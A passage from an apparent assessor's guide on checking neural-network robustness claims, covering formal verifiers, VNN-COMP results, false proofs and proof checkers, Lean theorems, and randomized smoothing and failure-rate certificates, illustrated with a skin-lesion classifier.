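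The third step splits the problem at the bend. If x1 is at least x2, the margin is 2 × x2, which is at least 0.4. If x1 is smaller than x2, h1 is 0 and the margin is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.6. One of the two cases must hold, so the margin is always at least 0.4, which is the true minimum.

| Each input may move by | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Splitting (true minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
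| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |

For the same network and input, the first method can prove any radius below 0.2, the second any below 0.3 and the third any below 0.4. A provider's certified radius therefore depends partly on the strength of its verification method.

Each neuron with a bend in its range can double the number of cases to check, so splitting on 20 such neurons can produce about a million cases. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) notes that verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks and simple claims, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Practical verifiers use linear bounds first, split only where those fail, and drop each case as soon as the bounds settle it.

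### Sound, complete and undecided

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false claim as proved. All three methods are sound in theory, because each can only underestimate the margin. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it either proves a claim or finds a counterexample. Splitting is complete for ReLU networks, but interval bounds alone are not.

For the small network, a verifier that uses only interval bounds returns "unknown" at radii of 0.2 and 0.4, even though the robustness claim is true at 0.2 and false at 0.4, because the two scores tie at (0.6, 0). The assessor therefore can't infer anything about the network from "unknown". A "timeout" from a complete verifier is no more informative, since a longer run might have proved or disproved the claim.

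The undecided cases can make a large difference to a headline figure. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six image classifiers contributed by Kaulen, who had trained them specifically to be provable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images. On the worst of the six networks, it proved the claim for 60.3 per cent of images and timed out on 14.3 per cent, so the claim could hold for anywhere between 60 and 75 per cent of images.

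By the same arithmetic, the skin company has proved its claim for 48 per cent of the photographs, and the true figure could be as high as 74 per cent. The assessor should record both numbers and count the 130 timeouts as neither passes nor failures. The assessor should also ask how many of the timeouts were on photographs of melanomas. If most were, the company has little proof for the cases that matter most, and should at least run attacks on those photographs and report the results.

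### What verifiers can handle

Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first solver of its kind made for neural networks. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that its developers used it to prove ten properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, but that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. Those networks have five inputs and 300 neurons each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 questions about the same networks with a limit of under two minutes per question.

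VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost, and whoever proposes a test sets the time limit for each question in it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools took part that year and that the best of them had converged on the same method, which combines linear bounds computed on graphics processors with splitting. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. α,β-CROWN won both years, and in 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition.

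The largest network in 2026 was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its images have 150,528 values each, the same number as the skin company's. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to every value. Eighteen is a small number, but a company can no longer say that its image classifier is too big for any proof.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, however. The competition also included two vision transformers, which have a more complicated design but fewer than 80,000 parameters each. For changes of one grey level, α,β-CROWN proved the claim for 123 of 200 images within 100 seconds each. The test excluded the easiest images, so the tool would do better on an ordinary sample, but it still had far more difficulty than with VGG16, which is nearly 2,000 times larger.

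Verification of language models is much further behind. The competition's only language test concerns two tiny networks with about 4,000 parameters each. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting lists. The claim to be checked was that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Two verifiers settled all 1,080 cases, finding that the claim held for 418 boxes and failed for 662.

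These proofs don't cover the model that produces the numbers, which is by far the larger part of the system. A new rewording may also fall outside the box. Proofs about chatbots would also be difficult because text has no natural radius. If each of 20 words in a question can be any of five synonyms, there are about 95 trillion versions, and a user can also write a different sentence. Ladner and colleagues cite early work towards verifying large GPT models, but the competition has no test for one. A provider that claims to have "formally verified" a chatbot has most likely proved something about a small filter in front of it, and the assessor should ask which part of the system was verified.

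### Why the verifier's verdict is not enough

Anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The assessor can do this for all 60 of the skin company's counterexamples in a few minutes. But most verifiers provide nothing comparable to check when they report that no counterexample exists, as Isac and colleagues point out. The assessor gets only a one-word answer from a program that may contain bugs and that performs an enormous number of rounded calculations.

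VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown" or a timeout, and it deducts 150 for a wrong answer. In 2025 the organisers counted 62 wrong answers from three tools. They then recounted, accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, because the same counterexample could give slightly different outputs on different hardware. The number of wrong answers rose by 433 to 495, and the number of claims counted as correctly proved fell by the same amount.

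Most of those 433 belonged to one tool, SobolBox, and the others may be borderline cases rather than mistakes. In 2026 the organisers stopped letting near misses count against a proof, because in principle the claim and the near miss could both be right. A claim that holds by less than a millionth is of little use to an assessor, whether or not it is correct. The provider can avoid this problem by proving that the margin stays above a small positive number, such as 0.001, instead of above 0.

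The 2026 totals also need careful reading, because 955 of the 1,135 results listed as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample came from Agate, an unfinished tool in which a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexample files. Such a bug is far less dangerous than a false proof. α,β-CROWN had one of the 1,135 results, and the tools in second and third place, Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

An assessor should also check what "proved" means for the tool being used. SobolBox's developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound", because the tool searches for the extremes of the output and can miss them. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. PyRAT's developers promise protection against rounding errors on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors. The provider should therefore name the mode and the hardware as well as the tool.

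Competitions can miss false proofs because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and rely on one tool to contradict another. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every image in the vision transformer test in 2023. No other tool could find a counterexample, and the result later turned out to be unsound. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 images in the same test, 77 more than the runner-up. This may be a real advance, but the score can't show whether it is, because the test contains hardly any images with known counterexamples.

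Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by training networks with hidden counterexamples. They trained each network to be wrong at a few chosen points but right when attacked anywhere nearby, and kept only the points that strong attacks couldn't find. This gave them 206 claims, across 26 small networks, that they knew were false. A sound verifier can fail to decide such a claim but must never prove it.

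| Verifier | False claims it "proved" |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 of 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 of 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 |

The last two tools couldn't process the transformers, so they were tested on fewer claims. All the false proofs were for networks with less common parts, such as average pooling, which replaces a block of values with its mean. No tool produced a false proof for the plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks. If the skin classifier uses an unusual layer, the assessor has more reason to doubt the verifier.

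Bugs can also help a dishonest provider. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined an earlier certifier, a program that calculates how much a network can amplify differences between inputs and uses this to decide whether an answer is robust. They trained a digit classifier with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which barely affects how much the network can amplify differences.

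The shrinking weights triggered a bug, and the certifier reported that 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had passed. An assessor who re-ran the same certifier on the same weights would have got the same result.

They found two more flaws in the same program. It passed any input whose scores were all equal, at any radius, and an attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input. Rounding could also make it calculate that a network with tiny weights doesn't stretch differences at all.

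### Re-running the proof with a second tool

The simplest remedy is to run a different verifier on the same weights and claims, but this only helps if the two tools don't share the faulty part. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both used a software library called auto_LiRPA, which handled average pooling as if the blocks being averaged never overlapped or left gaps, and gave no warning when they did. As a result, the two tools agreed on several false proofs, and an assessor who checked one against the other would not have caught the error. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

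Checking a result with a second verifier that uses the same solver is also risky. Marabou's developers suspected that their false proofs came from the way Marabou worked with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, and several of the 2026 tools also use Gurobi. If the skin company used α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, which works differently and came third in 2026, would be a better second check than NeuralSAT.

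The second tool will often be weaker than the first. On a test with 64 by 64 pixel photographs, α,β-CROWN proved 139 of 200 claims and PyRAT proved 75. If the second tool times out, it has neither confirmed nor refuted the proof, and the assessor has only the first tool's verdict. If it finds even one counterexample to a claim that the company listed as "verified", and running the network confirms it, the assessor has reason to stop relying on the whole appendix until the company explains the error.

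The assessor can re-run a random sample of the proofs instead of all of them. Suppose 12 of the company's 240 proofs are false, and the second tool would expose each false proof it examined. If the assessor picks 50 of the 240 at random, the chance of missing all 12 is about 6 per cent. At up to 1,000 seconds per photograph, the 50 runs take at most 14 hours. The assessor should choose the photographs, and should add some that the company listed as "timeout", in case the second tool finds counterexamples for them.

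A laboratory can also test the verifier itself by running the company's exact version and settings on Zhou and colleagues' false test claims. If the product has an unusual layer that the test networks lack, the laboratory can train a small network with that layer and hide a few counterexamples in it. A tool that passes may still have other bugs, but the test takes little effort and would have caught the pooling error.

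### Proof logs and independent checkers

A verifier can also write down its reasoning so that a much simpler program can check it. For the small network at a radius of 0.2, the log would start by assuming the opposite of the claim, that the margin can be 0 or less, and then show that this is impossible:

- Case 1, x1 ≥ x2. The margin is 2 × x2. Multiply x2 ≥ 0.2 by 2 to get a margin of at least 0.4, which contradicts the assumption.
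- Case 2, x1 ≤ x2. The margin is x1 + x2. Add x1 ≥ 0.4 and x2 ≥ 0.2 to get at least 0.6, which also contradicts it.

To check this log, a program has to confirm that the two cases cover everything, then multiply and add a few numbers. It doesn't need the verifier's complicated, error-prone code for choosing the cases and finding the multipliers. Isac and colleagues' method works like this on a larger scale. The log is a tree that branches at every split, and each leaf (end point) holds a list of multipliers that leads to a contradiction.

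They added such logs to Marabou and tested it on the aircraft networks. Marabou found no counterexample for 113 questions, and the checker confirmed every leaf of the log for 97 of them. The logs contained more than 1.46 million leaves in total, of which 77 failed the check. A slower but more exact solver then confirmed each of those 77 in under 20 seconds. All of Marabou's conclusions in this experiment were therefore correct, although some of the proofs it logged were not. Writing the logs added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking a log usually took much less time than finding the proof.

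The researchers had to switch off some of Marabou's faster techniques because the log couldn't record them. The method also didn't cover the step that simplifies a question before the search begins. A log can become enormous, because the number of cases can grow exponentially. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes to shorten the work by replacing the network with a simplified version. One part of the proof is then about the simplified network, and another shows that the conclusion about it also holds for the original.

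The assessor now has to trust the checker instead of the verifier, which is an improvement if the checker is small and separate. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's own checker was part of Marabou, which is convenient but less independent than an assessor would like. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) described a separate checker that calculates with exact numbers, written in a language in which its developers could also prove the checker correct, though they hadn't finished that proof. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reported the first checker for neural networks with a proof of its own correctness, and judged that proving a whole modern verifier correct would be close to infeasible.

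Few providers can supply a log today. Ladner and colleagues still describe requiring logs in the competition as "a longer term goal". A notified body can ask whether the provider's tool writes logs, but it would be unfair to reject a proof because the best available verifier doesn't write them. If there is a log, the assessor should run the checker on the provider's own weights and claims.

### Certifiers with a proof of their own

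Some certification methods are simple enough for researchers to prove the whole program correct. After finding the three flaws, Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with tools for proving that a program meets its specification. The certifier computes once an upper limit on how fast the gap between any two scores can change. It approves an answer only if the winning score leads every other score by more than that limit times the radius. It calculates with exact fractions, so the certifier itself makes no rounding errors.

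For the two-input network, the first layer can stretch a Euclidean distance by a factor of up to √2, and taking the difference of the two scores can stretch it by another √2. The limit is their product, 2. With a margin of 0.8, the certifier would approve any Euclidean radius below 0.4. No larger radius would be safe, since the nearest tie is at (0.6, 0), exactly 0.4 away. In a deep network such limits are usually much too high, so this kind of certifier works best on networks that their developers trained with it in mind.

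Their certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, so the skin company couldn't use it on an ordinary convolutional classifier without rebuilding the certifier or the product. Their proof also doesn't cover some rounding issues.

Researchers have also tried to check many certifiers at once. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes an automatic way to check that a certifier's design is sound for every possible network, not just those somebody has tried. This could catch a mistake in the mathematics, but a sound design is little help against mistakes in the code, such as the pooling bug.

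### Reading a machine-checked proof

A provider might go further and submit a proof written in Lean, a language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and the axioms, the statements Lean accepts without proof. The assessor can treat that as settled, regardless of who wrote the proof, how long it is or whether anybody understands it.

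The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem states the property the assessor cares about. Suppose the company's theorem is that the small network's answer stays the same within a radius of 1/5. In Lean, 1/5 is 0 if the 1 and the 5 are whole numbers, because whole-number division drops the remainder. The theorem would then cover only the original input, where it is trivially true. The kernel would accept it, and a reader in a hurry would take the radius to be 0.2.

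Other mistakes are just as easy to make. The weights in the Lean file may not be the product's weights. The definition of the perturbation set may accidentally contradict itself, so that no input belongs to it and the claim is trivially true. The theorem may require the answer to stay the same without requiring it to be correct, as Tobler and colleagues' definition of robustness does. Their definition also treats the network as a function of exact real numbers and resolves ties in favor of the class listed first. These are reasonable choices, but an assessor should know about them.

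Every assessor who receives a Lean proof should also check which axioms it depends on. Lean has a command that lists them in seconds. Most ordinary mathematics uses at most three standard axioms. If the list includes an extra one, such as the statement that a verifier's bounds are correct, the company has assumed what the assessor wanted proved. Any gap that the author left to fill in later also appears in the list.

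Until recently this was mostly theoretical, since writing such proofs took experts months or years. AI has changed that. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that the company's agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of a human proof of about 15,000 pages, and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

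AI is also good at writing verifiers. Two researchers had an AI coding tool write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 questions and got none wrong, a better record than that of several tools that people have developed for years. It still has no proof of correctness, so an assessor should re-run it to check its results, as with any other verifier.

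A provider may therefore soon be able to attach a machine-checked proof with little effort, and most of the assessor's work will then be reading the statement it proves. This is in one respect harder than reading a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians all over the world can recognise, because perhaps nobody outside the company has read the theorem about its skin classifier. The assessor should ask for a short file with the theorem and every definition it depends on, and have someone who didn't write them restate them in plain words. A person should then compare that restatement with the claim the company confirmed in writing.

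The assessor can also test the statement on cases with known answers. For the small network, the claim is false at a radius of 1/2. If the company replaces 1/5 with 1/2 and the kernel still accepts a proof, the definitions are wrong. In this example, the proof would be accepted because 1/2, like 1/5, evaluates to 0. For the skin classifier, the assessor can use the 60 photographs with counterexamples in the same way, because a correct version of the theorem cannot be proved for any of them.

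## Recomputing a statistical robustness certificate

The skin company's headline figure of 62 per cent, which comes from randomized smoothing, is much easier to check than the verifier's results in the appendix. An assessor who has the noise level and the vote counts can recompute every radius in a spreadsheet, and one who can also run the network on noisy photographs can collect fresh votes.

### From votes to a radius

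The company used the version of randomized smoothing that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. Earlier guarantees for the same idea were correct but gave smaller radii than they could have, according to a short history in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026). For a single photograph, the procedure has four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the photograph and add random noise to every colour value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, here 0.5. Run the network on each copy and note the most common label, say "suspicious".
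2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many of them get that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the share of votes that "suspicious" would get over all possible noise.
4. Convert the bound into a radius with the formula R = σ × Φ⁻¹(lower bound).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, turns a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.841 becomes 1 and 0.989 becomes 2.29. If the lower bound is 0.5 or less, the photograph gets no certificate.

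Suppose that 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label "suspicious". The observed share is 0.99, but the true share could be slightly lower, because the company may have been lucky with the noise. If the company accepts a 0.001 probability of error, the lower bound on the true share is about 0.989. The radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or 1.14 after rounding down. The company claims a radius of only 0.5, which needs a lower bound of about 0.841 and therefore roughly 84,500 votes for "suspicious".

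The usual lower bound is the Clopper-Pearson bound, the true share at which the probability of getting 99,000 or more votes is 0.001. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies the same procedure to image fingerprints, writes the bound as a point on a beta distribution, which spreadsheets can compute. In Excel, BETA.INV(0.001, 99000, 1001) gives the bound, and 0.5 times NORM.S.INV of the result gives the radius.

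The number of copies limits the radius, even if every copy gets the same label. This table uses noise of 0.5 and an error probability of 0.001, with radii rounded down:

| Noisy copies | Radius if 99 per cent agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.10 | 1.59 |
| 100,000 | 1.14 | 1.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.15 | 2.17 |

If the company reported a radius of 2.5 from 100,000 copies at this noise level, the assessor would know without running anything that it was wrong. A provider can legitimately use fewer copies. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used 10,000 with the same noise and error probability. The table shows that fewer copies make the certified radius smaller, but the certificate is just as valid.

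### Why the formula holds

Changing the photograph moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the change is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote can't shift much.

To put a number on this, Cohen and colleagues considered all networks that give "suspicious" 98.9 per cent of the votes on the original photograph, and looked for the one where "suspicious" loses the most votes when the cloud moves. Using a classic result from statistical testing, they showed that this worst-case network divides all possible images with a flat boundary at right angles to the change.

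For that network, the original photograph lies 2.29 standard deviations inside the "suspicious" side. A change of 0.5 is one standard deviation of the noise, so it leaves the photograph 1.29 standard deviations inside, where "suspicious" still gets about 90 per cent of the votes. The vote is tied only when the change reaches 2.29 standard deviations, which is the certified radius. Any other network with the same votes on the original photograph gives "suspicious" at least as large a share of the votes after a change of the same size.

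The argument doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it works for networks of any size and design. The radius is also the largest that the vote shares alone can justify, as Cohen and colleagues proved.

The cat-and-dog classifier is a good test of the company's code because its boundary is flat. Its true Euclidean radius is about 1.44. With noise of 0.5, about 99.8 per cent of noisy copies should get the label "cat", and 100,000 copies should give a radius of about 1.40. If the company's software reports 1.6, it has an error, because that is larger than the true radius.

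### How sampling can spoil the guarantee

The company has to choose the label from the first batch of copies and count votes for it in the second. Suppose the classifier is equally likely to label a copy "suspicious" or "benign". A label chosen beforehand then has at most a 0.1 per cent probability of receiving a certificate by chance. If the company instead chooses whichever label won the 100,000 votes in the second batch, that probability doubles, because either label could receive a certificate by chance.

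If the company re-runs the test on a failed photograph 100 times with new noise and keeps the best result, the chance of a false certificate can rise to about 9.5 per cent. The final vote count would not reveal this. The assessor should ask for the logs of every run, including the failures, and for the rule the company used to decide when to stop.

Adding copies after a disappointing result is a milder form of the same mistake. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) explains that the first test has already used up the permitted error. One of its remedies is to check the votes at planned points, after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on. The first check gets half of the permitted error probability, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth. These shares never add up to more than the whole, however many checks there are, so the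 company can stop as soon as the result is clear. This also saves computing, because it may be clear long before the 100,000th copy that a photograph cannot be certified.

Some companies may replace the exact lower bound with an approximation. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that approximate intervals can overstate the bound when the sample is small or the vote is close to unanimous. When every vote agrees, the usual textbook approximation gives a margin of error of zero, and so an infinite radius instead of 1.90.

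An independent run catches most of these problems. The assessor picks 30 of the 310 photographs, draws new noise and counts the votes again. At the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed in 2019, this takes under an hour. On a photograph with about 99,000 votes, two runs with the same model and settings will rarely differ by more than about 130 votes. If the company reports 99,000 and the assessor gets 98,200, the photograph may still qualify at radius 0.5, but chance can't explain the difference. The company has probably used different weights, preprocessing or noise settings.

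### Checking the 62 per cent

The division is right, since 310 out of 500 is 62 per cent. The company's 99.9 per cent confidence, which covers only chance error in sampling the noise, allows for an average of up to 0.5 false certificates among the 500 photographs. The chance of three or more is below 2 per cent. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects the total for false certificates, but it makes little difference here. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 61.4 per cent of the 500 photographs truly meet the claim.

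The choice of photographs matters more. It is why the range given earlier for future photographs runs from 58 to 66 per cent. That range is a 95 per cent interval, about two standard errors either side of 62 per cent, where the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. Testing more noisy copies of each photograph doesn't narrow this interval, so a narrower one requires more photographs.

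Even that interval is too narrow if the photographs aren't independent. If the company photographed each of 250 patients twice and the paired images are nearly identical, it effectively has 250 observations, and the interval widens to about 56 to 68 per cent.

The mix of cases can move the figure further. Suppose the 310 consist of 270 of the 400 benign lesions and 40 of the 100 melanomas. The certified accuracy is then 67.5 per cent for benign lesions and 40 per cent for melanomas. In a surgery where one lesion in 100 is a melanoma, the same classifier would have an overall certified accuracy of about 67 per cent, which is outside the interval. The figure for melanomas would still be 40 per cent, with an interval of roughly 30 to 50 per cent because the test set contains only 100 of them.

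### The product has to vote too

The certificates cover only the voting classifier, so the company can't rely on them if it sells the faster plain network. But the product can answer using 100 copies instead of 100,000, with a procedure that Cohen and colleagues describe. With two labels and an error probability of 0.001, the classifier then abstains unless the leading label gets at least 67 votes.

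Someone who tampers with the photograph may be able to exploit the abstentions. If the certified radius is only just 0.5, a change of slightly less than 0.5 may leave "suspicious" with barely more than half of the votes, and the product will then usually decline to answer. The certificate rules out a switch to "benign" but not an abstention. The assessor should find out what the screen shows when the classifier abstains, and whether a busy doctor could mistake it for good news.

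Voting also lowers accuracy, because the network has to recognise lesions through heavy noise. In the 2019 ImageNet experiments, accuracy fell from 67 per cent with noise of 0.25 to 57 per cent with 0.5 and 44 per cent with 1.0. Companies usually have to train the network on noisy images to get useful certificates. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training can make the network less accurate on clean images.

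The skin company could have reached a radius of 0.5 with noise of 0.25 if the lower bound was at least 0.977. It should explain why it chose noise of 0.5, and report how many melanomas the plain network and the voting version each find. If voting misses five more melanomas in every 100, the company is giving up a lot of detection to get the certificates.

A certificate can also accompany a wrong answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and that other label may be the correct one. In a surgery nobody knows the diagnosis yet, so a certificate on a new photograph can't show that the answer is right or that nobody has tampered with the image. They worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections, but concede that a limited guarantee can still improve security.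 It probably does for this product, as long as the screen never presents a large radius as confidence in the diagnosis.

### Newer versions of the method

A provider in 2026 may well submit a more elaborate procedure than the 2019 one. The simplest change is to clean up each noisy copy with a second model before it reaches the classifier. The formula stays the same, but the certificate now covers the cleaning model as well, so the product has to contain it. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same lower bound to models that process both images and text.

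Other providers choose the noise level separately for each photograph. The original theorem doesn't allow this, because a small change to the photograph might also change the noise level. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the guarantee still holds if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region. Its method uses a second voting model to choose the level and certify that it is constant. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and each model gets half of the error probability. To check such a file, an assessor needs both models' votes for every photograph.

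Sampling requires so many runs that researchers have looked for shortcuts. Lin and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a calculation and report that this reduces the computation needed for certification almost tenfold. An assessor can't check this kind of certificate by recounting votes and needs someone who can follow the calculation.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) cuts the certification step from 1,950 runs per image to one, not counting the 50 runs that choose the label. On ImageNet, this faster check approved 56 per cent of images at a radius of 0.14, compared with 70 per cent for ordinary smoothing. It also gives up the guarantee for each image. It guarantees only that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs (5 per cent in the ImageNet test) will be approved even though a change has flipped the answer.

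An average like this could hide a serious problem in the skin classifier. One in five of the company's test photographs shows a melanoma, so if all the wrong approvals fell on melanomas, an overall limit of 5 per cent would allow wrong approvals for a quarter of them. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't hold for any particular class, so a provider who uses the method should not call the results robustness certificates for individual patients.

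### Certifying a failure rate instead

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a different kind of statistical certificate, designed with the AI Act in mind. It is about how often a random change alters the answer, rather than whether any change within a radius can.

In the first stage of the procedure, a public authority sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of changes that the system must withstand, such as glare or scratches on a lens. In the second, the provider estimates the failure rate with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, neither of which needs the model's weights. The system passes if an upper bound on its failure rate is below the acceptable rate.

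*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) describes the calculation for one image. The tool repeatedly makes random changes to the image and records the highest score the network gives any wrong label each time. It then fits a bell curve to these scores and uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong label would score above a chosen threshold. In one example, the scores averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which gives a robustness score of about 96 per cent.

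A wrong answer with a confidence score below the threshold doesn't count as a failure. This makes sense if the product warns the user when its confidence is low. But for a two-class skin classifier that shows only a label, a threshold of 0.6 would exclude every wrong answer with a score between 0.5 and 0.6.

Levy and Katz found that the scores followed a bell curve for fewer than 13 per cent of 10,000 test images. For the rest, the tool transforms the scores mathematically and tests the fit again. It reports failure if the fit is still poor.

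gRoMA assesses a whole class of images by averaging the scores of a sample. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested it on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, using 100 images per class. The average scores ran from 99.52 per cent for cats and ships to 99.91 per cent for aeroplanes. The tool scores only images that the network classifies correctly, so a skin classifier that misses 30 of 100 melanomas would be scored only on the other 70.

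These scores are less precise than they look. Levy and colleagues allowed an error of 5 percentage points, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst classes. They calculated that the chance of a larger error is below 0.16 per cent, but this assumes that individual scores stay within five standard deviations of their average. If scores can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the same inequality shows only that the chance of a 100-image average overstating the true average by 5 points or more is at most 61 per cent.

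Levy and Perl's main example is an emergency braking camera, for which they borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. They describe how a provider would run the test but report no measured failure rate for any braking system. Their evidence that the method is accurate comes from earlier work. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) compared RoMA with exact counts on networks small enough for exact counting, and the two agreed to within 1 per cent. An error of 1 per cent is small for a score of 96 per cent, but it is ten million times larger than one in a billion.

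A limit that strict also depends on a part of the bell curve that nobody has observed. One in a billion is a point six standard deviations above the average, and 10,000 random samples will rarely include one beyond 4.5. A test of fit can't check the curve where there are no samples. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to approval of an unsafe system.

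A provider with a more modest claim can count failures. If 4,600 independent random changes to a photograph never alter the answer, the failure rate for changes of that kind is below 0.1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. This method requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, and an assessor can repeat the test in minutes.

Neither approach protects against an attacker who searches for rare failures, and Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks from their certificate. For the cat-and-dog classifier, the sampled failure rate would be practically zero, although an attacker could make it label the cat a dog with changes of the same size. Randomized smoothing also uses random noise, but the product returns the vote as its answer, and the theorem then limits what any attacker can do within the radius.

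Levy and Perl argue that their certificate would satisfy the AI Act's demand for evidence of robustness, and that notified bodies could reproduce it without seeing inside the model. Not needing to see inside the model is a real advantage, since notified bodies may find it hard to obtain the weights. But the claim about satisfying the Act goes too far, because Levy and Perl themselves write that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate. Until an authority does, the provider would choose both the limit and the range of changes, and could pick values that its system is sure to pass.

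The skin company could still use such a test for dust on the lens or noise in the camera sensor, which fall under Article 15's paragraph on errors and faults. It would have to justify its failure rate and show that its artificial dust resembles real dust. The recomputed smoothing certificates are much better evidence of compliance with the paragraph on deliberate manipulation.

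## Getting the assumptions disclosed

An assessor can recount every vote correctly and still miss a difference between the company's test script and its app. For example, the script might shrink each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and pass it directly to the classifier, while the app first saves the shrunken photograph as an ordinary image file. Saving rounds every colour value to the nearest of 256 levels. Each value moves by at most half a level, which is too small to see, but across all 150,528 values the changes typically add up to a Euclidean distance of about 0.44.

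The certificate covers changes of less than 0.5 from the photograph in the script. Rounding uses up 0.44 of that, so the company can guarantee only that the app's answer stays the same under further changes of less than about 0.06. The theorem is still correct, but it assumes that the classifier starts from the unrounded photograph, and the app gives it the rounded one.

A premise like this can be left out without anyone being dishonest. The engineer who wrote the script may never have seen the app's code, and the app's developer may never have read the theorem. Other premises stay unwritten because the whole team knows them or a tool sets them by default.

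Premises also get lost when people summarise a result. Christensen and colleagues built an aircraft collision-avoidance system from a neural network and a table that stores the right answer wherever the network is wrong. They guarantee "100% correct outputs across the entire discretized input space". "Discretized" means they checked only the points of a grid, not the situations between them. "Correct" means the system agrees with the much larger table of advice it was built to replace, including any mistakes in it. The version that tells pilots to turn left or right also assumes that both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second. The paper discloses these limits, but a brochure that quoted only "100% correct" would omit them.

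### Seven kinds of assumption

Sorting the assumptions by kind makes it easier to see that one is missing. There is no official classification, but these seven kinds cover most robustness proofs:

- Input assumptions describe what reaches the classifier, including the image size, the colour scale and any rounding.
- Model assumptions identify the weights, the layers and any extra step such as the majority vote.
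- Arithmetic assumptions concern rounding inside the calculation. Theorems usually treat numbers as exact, and computers don't.
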